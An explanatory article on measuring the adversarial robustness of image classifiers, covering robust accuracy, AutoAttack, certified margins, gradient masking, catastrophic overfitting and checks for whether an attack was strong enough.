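# Why a Classifier Resists Adversarial Inputs, and How to Measure It Beyond Accuracy

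## What robust accuracy measures and what could explain it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately makes small changes to its input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks that classify ordinary images well can fail on images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. An adversarial example is an input that has been altered within a stated limit and that the classifier gets wrong because of the change. The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack program has searched for such changes. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right when the inputs are unaltered.

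Robust accuracy can be high for three reasons. The inputs may lie far from any point where the classifier changes its answer, the output may change only slowly as the input changes, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. Distinguishing these cases takes measurements beyond robust accuracy. Most of the evidence on those measurements comes from image classifiers under small pixel changes, so it may not apply to text or malware classifiers.

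### The classifier and the attacker's limits

For each input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, often called logits, and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values each).

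A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as classifying a malicious program as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its gradients (the direction and rate at which the output changes with each input value), while a black-box attacker works only from the model's outputs. The paper recommends assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker fully knows how the defence works.

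Researchers usually limit the attacker by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest size allowed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$ as the most common CIFAR setting. Image files store colour values as integers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

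Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of an image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that researchers commonly allow in $\ell_2$ tests on the same images. A budget must also be small enough to leave the image recognizable. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

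Real attackers don't have to keep their changes to an input within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to work with and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Resisting norm-bounded attacks is weaker evidence that a model will resist realistic ones.

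### How an attack searches

For an input $x$ with correct class $c$, an attack looks for a change $\delta$ for which $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ and the classifier no longer returns $c$ for $x + \delta$. Nobody can try every point in a region of 3,072 dimensions, and random sampling easily misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

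Most attacks therefore follow the gradient. They take a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class, and change the input so as to raise it. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, each step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, c))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows which way to move each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget and can restart many times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)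 takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ from the original image.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images instead of the originals. Their wider CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the network and budget held fixed, its accuracy fell as the amount of searching increased, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

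PGD has weaknesses of its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to its fixed step size, to the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), and to the habit of relying on one kind of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune by hand:

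- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, a ratio of differences between scores, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where the two APGD attacks accept any change within the budget.
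- Square is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models (models without random components) from published defences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13. The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255: one from Mądry and colleagues, and two from 2020 defences by Zhang and Xu and by Pang and colleagues.

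| Accuracy (%) | Mądry | Zhang and Xu | Pang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14 | 90.25 | 93.52 |
| APGD-CE | 44.75 | 71.40 | 89.48 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28 | 37.54 | 0.00 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75 | 38.99 | 0.00 |
| Square | 53.10 | 66.88 | 35.82 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 36.45 | 0.00 |
| Originally reported | 47.04 | 68.7 | 31.4 |

Ranking these networks by APGD-CE alone would reverse their correct order. The Pang network loses four percentage points of accuracy under that attack, but all of its accuracy under two of the others.

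### Why the figure can only err upwards

Salvatore and colleagues define true robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no change within the budget causes an error. An attack can only estimate this fraction. When it finds an adversarial example, anyone can verify the failure by running the model on the altered image. An input is counted as robust when the attack finds nothing, but an adversarial example may still exist. The measured robust accuracy on a given test set is therefore at least as high as the true one.

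*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines the absence of adversarial examples separately from the failure of a particular attack to find any. A tester can directly observe only the attack's failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof, so the default assumption should be that the defence doesn't work. On this view, a failed attack is strong evidence of robustness only if there is good reason to think the attack was strong. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure that produced them. That seems right for images too. "53% robust accuracy" is incomplete without the attack and the perturbation limit, as in "53% under AutoAttack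 at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$".

Like other attacks, AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a leaderboard built around AutoAttack, invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a specific model, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest an overestimate.

A proof can sometimes set a lower bound on robust accuracy that is close to the upper bound found by an attack. Croce and Hein tested a network whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 93.96% of the inputs correctly, so the true value must lie between those figures. Few networks have bounds this close.

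### A guaranteed distance from margin and slope

Proofs of this kind require quantities that describe the model without reference to any attack. The first is the input margin, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the predicted class, or equivalently the input's distance to the decision boundary. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds the budget. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) notes that computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable.

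The logit margin is far easier to obtain, because it takes only one run of the model. It is the gap between the two largest scores, $\gamma(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x)$, where $c$ now stands for the predicted class. But it measures a distance between outputs, which does not by itself determine how far the input has to move to close the gap.

What connects the two margins is the rate at which the scores change. Take a neighbourhood of radius $r$ around $x$, and write $g_j = f_c - f_j$ for the gap between the top class and some other class $j$. Suppose that inside the neighbourhood none of these gaps changes by more than $L$ per unit of input. The smallest such $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the gaps. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived the guarantee that follows, and Khazem (2026),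 in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, gives a proof short enough to repeat. After a change $\delta$ that stays inside the neighbourhood,

$$g_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x) - L\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \gamma(x) - L\|\delta\|.$$

The first inequality holds because the gap can shrink by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The second holds because every gap starts out at least as large as the logit margin, which is the smallest of them. The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\| < \gamma(x)/L$, and while it is positive class $c$ still has the highest score. So

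$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \min\{\,r,\ \gamma(x)/L\,\}.$$

The cap at $r$ is there because the argument knows nothing about slopes outside the neighbourhood.

Suppose an image has a logit margin of 2, and within a radius of at least 0.04 the gaps change by at most $L = 50$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. The prediction then holds for every change smaller than 2/50 = 0.04. That radius exceeds the usual budget of 8/255, so no attack within the budget can succeed on this image. An $L$ of 50 requires an average sensitivity of only about 0.016 per pixel value, because the slope of a gap in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the sum of its sensitivities to all 3,072 pixel values.

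A reader checking someone else's certificate should find out what its $L$ bounds. If $L$ bounds how fast each score changes, rather than how fast the gap between two scores changes, the guaranteed distance is $\gamma/(2L)$, because one score can fall while the other rises. With the same numbers, that distance is 0.02, which is no longer enough to cover the perturbation budget.

A guaranteed distance below the budget doesn't show that the model is vulnerable, because the bound can be very loose for deep networks, although it is exact for linear classifiers. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons: a tight limit on the slope is hard to compute, and even a tight limit describes only the worst case. The steepest spot in the neighbourhood sets $L$ even if no path to the boundary crosses it, and even if the gap there is growing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural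 Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that any successful attack gives an upper limit on the input margin, just as the slope argument gives a lower one. If PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 0.06 from the image above, the input margin lies somewhere between 0.04 and 0.06.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change which score is largest for any input, so the classifier gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. The logit margin is now 20 and $L$ is 500, but their ratio is still 0.04. A larger logit margin or a smaller Lipschitz constant than a rival classifier's therefore shows nothing about robustness on its own.

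Attack results, however, can depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, after dividing them by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, the softmax gave the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to use. Dividing the scores changed none of the network's decisions but made PGD's assessment much more accurate. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

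### Three explanations and the order to check them

A classifier may resist attacks because its decision boundary is far from its inputs. If the distance from each input to the boundary exceeds the attack budget, no attack in the threat model can change the predicted label, including attacks not yet invented. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger perturbations or to the model's confidence scores. The scores may still change considerably within the budget, so users who rely on them have less protection than users who rely only on the label.

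**A slow response.** A small $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the input changes, and a proven upper bound on $L$ can yield a certificate. It also keeps the label stable, but only if the logit margin is large enough. A model that gives every class nearly the same score can respond very slowly to its input and still change its label after a tiny perturbation. A slow response relative to the logit margin is therefore one reason a boundary may be distant, though a boundary can be distant without it.

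A model can have high robust accuracy because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and the next attacker may find them. Carlini and colleagues describe this in terms of gradient masking, which can stop an optimiser from finding harmful changes without making the set of such changes any smaller. Someone who deploys the model because of its robust accuracy is relying on attackers being no better than the original testers.

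Different explanations can also account for different parts of a single score. The Zhang and Xu defence had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, which AutoAttack reduced to 36.45%. About 32 points of the original score were therefore due to attack failure. The remaining 36 may reflect distance from the decision boundary, or may include more attack failure.

An assessor should first check whether the attack was strong enough. If the model seems robust only because the attack failed, it is unsafe to rely on. A weak attack also makes decision boundaries seem further away than they are, since most distance estimates come from attacks. The assessor should next measure distance to the boundary, which shows whether the label holds at the stated budget and how much room is left beyond it. Smoothness comes third, because it helps explain a distance already measured and tight bounds on $L$ take a lot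 of computation. If the model comes with a proven upper bound on $L$, the assessor can instead start by computing the guaranteed distance $\gamma/L$ for each input, and needs the attack only where that distance is less than the budget.

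## How gradient masking makes a vulnerable classifier look robust

PGD and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack use the model's gradient to choose their steps. A gradient that is zero, random or misdirected can make all of these attacks fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an earlier definition from Papernot and colleagues, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples.

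*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design guarantees gradient masking. For example, a defence that rounds its input has obfuscated gradients whatever weights the network learns. Masking can also arise in training, when a network learns weights that make its gradients misleading, even though its design didn't make this inevitable. Readers can often spot obfuscated gradients from a defence's description, but detecting masking that arises in training takes experiments.

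### Three designs that break the gradient

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The defences are now outdated, but the three faults behind them still occur.

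A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is incorrect, often because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Buckman and colleagues built an attack for such inputs, trained the model against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed the model's output, but computed the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly with the colour value, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that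 Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept without any encoding, because the encoded model had trained against a weak attack.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off a random selection of neurons on every run, so the gradient from one run may not match the network used in the next. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs before each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation size of 0.031.

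The third fault is a gradient that can vanish (shrink towards zero) or explode (grow without limit) because the computation is too long. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Differentiating through that process is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. The BPDA attack avoided differentiating through the long computation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

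Newer defences show the same pattern. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined a defence that compresses images and found that attacks did about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, which means the gradient was giving them little or no help.

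### A gradient that rounds to zero

Croce and Hein's network with very large scores showed that rounding alone can mask a gradient, and the arithmetic for a single image shows how. Take a classifier with two classes that gives an image scores of 60 for the correct class and −60 for the wrong one, a logit gap of 120. The softmax function gives the wrong class a probability of

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{e^{-60}}{e^{60}+e^{-60}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{120}} \approx e^{-120} \approx 7.7\times 10^{-53}.$$

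The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4\times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the wrong class's probability as 0 and the correct class's as 1.

For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each score is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Here that gives $1-1=0$ and $0-0=0$. The computer multiplies these zeros by the rates at which the scores change with each pixel, so the gradient for the image is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move, however many steps it runs.

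The decision boundary may still be close to the image. If the gap of 120 shrinks steadily by 5,000 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance in the worst direction, it reaches zero at 120/5,000 = 0.024, which is inside the usual budget of 0.031. An evaluation with PGD would nevertheless count this image as robust.

Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the gap to 12. The wrong class's probability is then about $6\times 10^{-6}$, and the gradient with respect to the scores has entries of about that size. PGD still takes a full step because it uses only the sign of the image gradient. Rescaling the scores doesn't move the decision boundary. An attacker can also get a usable gradient from a loss computed directly from the scores, without a softmax. Starting from a random point is less reliable because the gap may be just as large there.

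### Masking in models that nobody tried to defend

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinarily trained networks. Their networks classify whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The assumed attacker is a ballot printer who wants a bubble that looks empty to count as a vote. The researchers used common network designs because the methods inside real tabulators weren't public.

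They trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on plainly filled and plainly empty bubbles, then ran PGD against it on 1,000 bubbles it classified correctly. The first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000. A linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients. In one example that they worked by hand, the scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times 10^{-43}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number this small can be stored only at reduced precision, and some hardware and software replace it with zero, as happened in their calculation. With a gap of 120 between the scores, the probability would be too small to store at all and would always become zero.

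Mahmood and colleagues then used the difference between the two scores as the attack's loss. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under APGD, the automatic version of PGD in AutoAttack, with each loss. One network was trained only on clear bubbles, and the other on a set that also contained ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
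| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so accuracy above zero in the last column means the search failed. For the network trained with ambiguous marks, the attack using cross-entropy gave an accuracy of 30.4% at 8/255, when the true figure is zero. The network trained on clear bubbles had zero gradients throughout the first step, yet it also kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under the better attack. Masked gradients make a test uninformative, but the model may still resist small changes.

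Differentially private training can cause gradient masking even though it isn't designed as a defence against adversarial examples. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) showed this in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, though Mahmood and colleagues later believed that all earlier cases had come from such defences. Differentially private training limits how much a model reveals about individual training examples by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding noise. An earlier paper by Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some privacy settings also made models more robust. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the effect on MNIST digits. With heavy noise and a loose cap, PGD's success rate against one small network levelled off below 100%. They then ran the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class. Within an $\ell_2$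 distance of 1, it succeeded on 98.3% of images against the private model and 19.1% against the same network trained normally. The private model was much easier to fool, although PGD had made it look more robust. A second architecture showed no such plateau, so privacy training doesn't always have this effect.

Compressing a network for small devices can also mask its gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision, contain rounding steps whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can avoid this problem by building the adversarial example on a full-precision copy and using it against the quantized model.

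### Logit pairing

Training meant to produce robustness can produce masking instead. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the scores for an image differ from the scores for its attacked copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\delta$ is the input change found by the training attack, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the output change slowly with the input, but it measures the output change only at the $\delta$ this attack finds. A model can reduce the penalty by responding slowly in every direction, or by becoming flat only in the directions the attack searches and staying steep elsewhere. Only a slow response in every direction helps against a different attack.

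Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested comparing the attacked image with either the clean image or the attack's random starting point. Comparing it with the clean image worked well in the runs that survived. Comparing it with the random starting point rewarded the model for flattening the same gradient that the attack used, which destroyed the model's robustness. Pan calls this a masking feedback loop. The loop doesn't always occur. A method called FGSM-PGI also compares the attacked image with its starting point, which is derived from earlier training, yet it kept 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in Pan's comparison table.

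Pairing with the clean image doesn't prevent gradient masking by itself either. Pan combined it with a second, related penalty, and two of four CIFAR-10 runs ended with masked gradients, while the other two averaged 50.7% under AutoAttack. Cascade adversarial training also kept the scores for clean and attacked images close together, but it showed no sign of masking. It was one of two 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break, although its accuracy was only about 15% at the small budget of 0.015. A model trained with pairing may or may not mask its gradients, so a claim that it is robust needs to be tested with an attack unlike the one it trained on.

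### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a multi-step attack such as PGD takes roughly ten times the computation of ordinary training. Fast adversarial training saves most of that computation by using a single-step attack, usually FGSM. In some runs, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero partway through training, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the model has become robust only to the attack it trained on.

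Pan retrained a standard network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches. In one such interval:

- accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
- the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction, which is 1 when they agree fully, fell from 0.82 to 0.

By the end of training, FGSM was pushing images in a direction unrelated to the model's errors. The resulting images didn't fool the model, so it was in effect training on clean data, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy. A weak multi-step attack didn't reveal the problem, because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed.

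Wong, Rice and Kolter identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020, and *SORA* (2026) credits them with showing that a random starting point for FGSM can prevent it. Random starts are unreliable at larger budgets. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the final model trained with random starts at 16/255 scored 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under ten steps of PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned, so that one step remains a fair guide to the whole neighbourhood. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, their method averaged 48.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and varied little between runs, while random starts averaged 43.1% and varied a lot.

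Researchers still don't agree on what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early symptom: shortly before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the collapse as the model forgetting features that several classes share. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer. They suggest that the FGSM change comes to carry a pattern specific to the correct class, and the model learns to read the label from that pattern. In their training runs, the model was at least as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, as one would expect if the attack revealed the label.

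Pan offers an explanation for why training doesn't correct the fault. Pan kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while the model lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, training barely pushes the weights back toward the average. This could happen in the same way as in the zero-gradient example, where a network widens its logit gaps without changing any prediction and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially. Pan only sketches this mechanism and doesn't prove that it occurs in large networks.

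The drift account suggests resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Adding this step to Pan's paired training prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs, but, as Pan acknowledges, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The step doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. The drift and backdoor accounts seem compatible, since drift concerns how the weights reach the collapsed state and the backdoor concerns what the model has learned by then.

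### A front end that misleads AutoAttack's gradient attacks

In most of the cases above, inspecting the gradients would reveal a fault, such as a rounding step or many zeros. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced masking without such a fault. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier, froze the classifier, and gave this front end at most one epoch of adversarial training at a very low learning rate. The front end changed images very little. Every part of the combined model was differentiable, and the front end had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through.

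On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 91% to 0%. With the front end, the model kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. But the black-box Square attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and a version of BPDA that ignored the front end when computing gradients reduced it to 0%. The complete AutoAttack would have revealed the model's vulnerability, but only because it includes Square.

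Boytsov and colleagues then removed that safeguard by combining three such models and choosing one at random for each query. This ensemble kept 74% accuracy under Square but 3% under BPDA. As a control, they tested three models without front ends, which kept 76% under Square but only 2% under PGD, so the random choice defeated Square and the front ends defeated the gradient attacks. In the most extreme case, an ensemble of classifiers with some adversarial training scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under attacks built on the classifier without its front end. The best CIFAR-10 model they cite from the RobustBench leaderboard scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but people who run AutoAttack on their own models may not know that. AutoAttack prints a warning and suggests its version for randomized models, which contains only gradient attacks.

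The gradients also showed no numerical problems. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% of the values were smaller than 0.01. Attacks that followed them still moved away from adversarial examples. Why such brief training has this effect remains unexplained.

### Whether a costlier attack is worth anything

Some designers of these defences argued that the heavy computation an attack requires is itself a protection. Xie and colleagues, whose 2018 defence randomly resizes and pads each image, dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Song and colleagues set aside direct attacks on PixelDefend partly because they require so much computation.

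Gradient masking can offer some protection in practice, because real attackers have limited time and queries, and many can't inspect the model. Someone who could only query Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble, and who knew no better method than the Square attack, would have had little success. Athalye and colleagues note that one defence they broke, which rebuilds images from small patches, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the rebuilding works. A claim of robustness against only such attackers can be honest and useful if it states that limit.

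Slowing an attacker down does not make a model more robust. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack instead of one, nothing has improved. A defence also usually slows down only one method of attack. EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence from 32.8% to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even when an attack had to fool the model ten times out of ten to count as successful. Against the front-end models, the PGD attack that failed used 50 steps and five restarts, or up to 250 gradient computations per image, while the BPDA attack that succeeded used ten steps and five restarts, or up to 50. For the ballot classifiers, the attacker only had to change the loss function. Randomness does make attacks require more computation, such as the ten runs per step needed against stochastic activation pruning, but a tenfold increase is a weak barrier. Anyone who claims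 that a defence protects a model by slowing attacks should report how much computation the most efficient attack known to work needs, since an attacker has no reason to use one that fails.

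## Testing whether the attack was strong enough

A tester who suspects that an attack missed adversarial examples can start with a few extra attack runs, which are easy to set up. The tester can then inspect the attack's individual steps, and after that run the same attack on a copy of the model modified so that it is certain to have adversarial examples. Writing a new attack specifically for the model takes the most work. Any of these checks can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that an attack was strong enough.

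### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that often appear when a model masks its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve its result, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
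- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attack could replace the image with one from another class, so it should always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it permits every change that a smaller budget permits.

The ballot classifier trained with ambiguous marks clearly showed the last sign, and Mahmood and colleagues saw similarly irregular results with VGG-16, a different network design.

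Other cases are less clear. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared several attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 models. One model used Zhang and Wang's Feature Scatter defence and kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. FGSM was weaker than PGD, the attack with an unlimited budget always succeeded, and doubling the budget lowered accuracy by six points. A black-box attack beat PGD by only half a point. Someone checking those four signs would probably have accepted the result, but AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 39%.

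Gomes proposes another sign, a large gap between the results of a one-step attack and those of the strongest attack available. The gap was 32.5 points for Feature Scatter, compared with 7.5 for a model trained with PGD at the same budget. This sign also applies to catastrophic overfitting, but using it requires the tester to already have a strong attack.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes one such defence, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network each time it runs. The network learns how much noise to use during adversarial training. The defence's designers had reported none of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete, but many researchers have treated the absence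 of all five signs as proof that a model's gradients are sound.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked both with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EoT, which averages out the noise in the gradient. The table shows accuracy for two network designs, with noise added to the weights. They trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the transformer DeiT-S on all 1,000 classes.

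| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

On ResNet-50 at 4/255, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy over adversarial training alone, but it actually lowered robust accuracy by more than six. The network still had 44.5% robust accuracy, presumably because of the adversarial training. The defence probably passes the checklist because its noise makes each gradient less accurate but not useless, so PGD still gains from extra steps and a larger budget, as it would on an unmasked model.

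Averaging was not enough without an iterative attack. Under single-step FGSM with EoT, the noisy DeiT-S networks still looked slightly more robust than the one without noise. A tester should therefore use an iterative attack with EoT on any model with a random component, even if the checklist shows no problems.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The warning signs come from comparing the final results of different attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines how a single attack behaves on each image. It defines six indicators, each linked to a particular fault and its remedy.

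| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the computer returns an error | Approximate the faulty component (BPDA), or avoid the unstable calculation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image | Average over random variations (EoT) |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
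| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Build a stand-in that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

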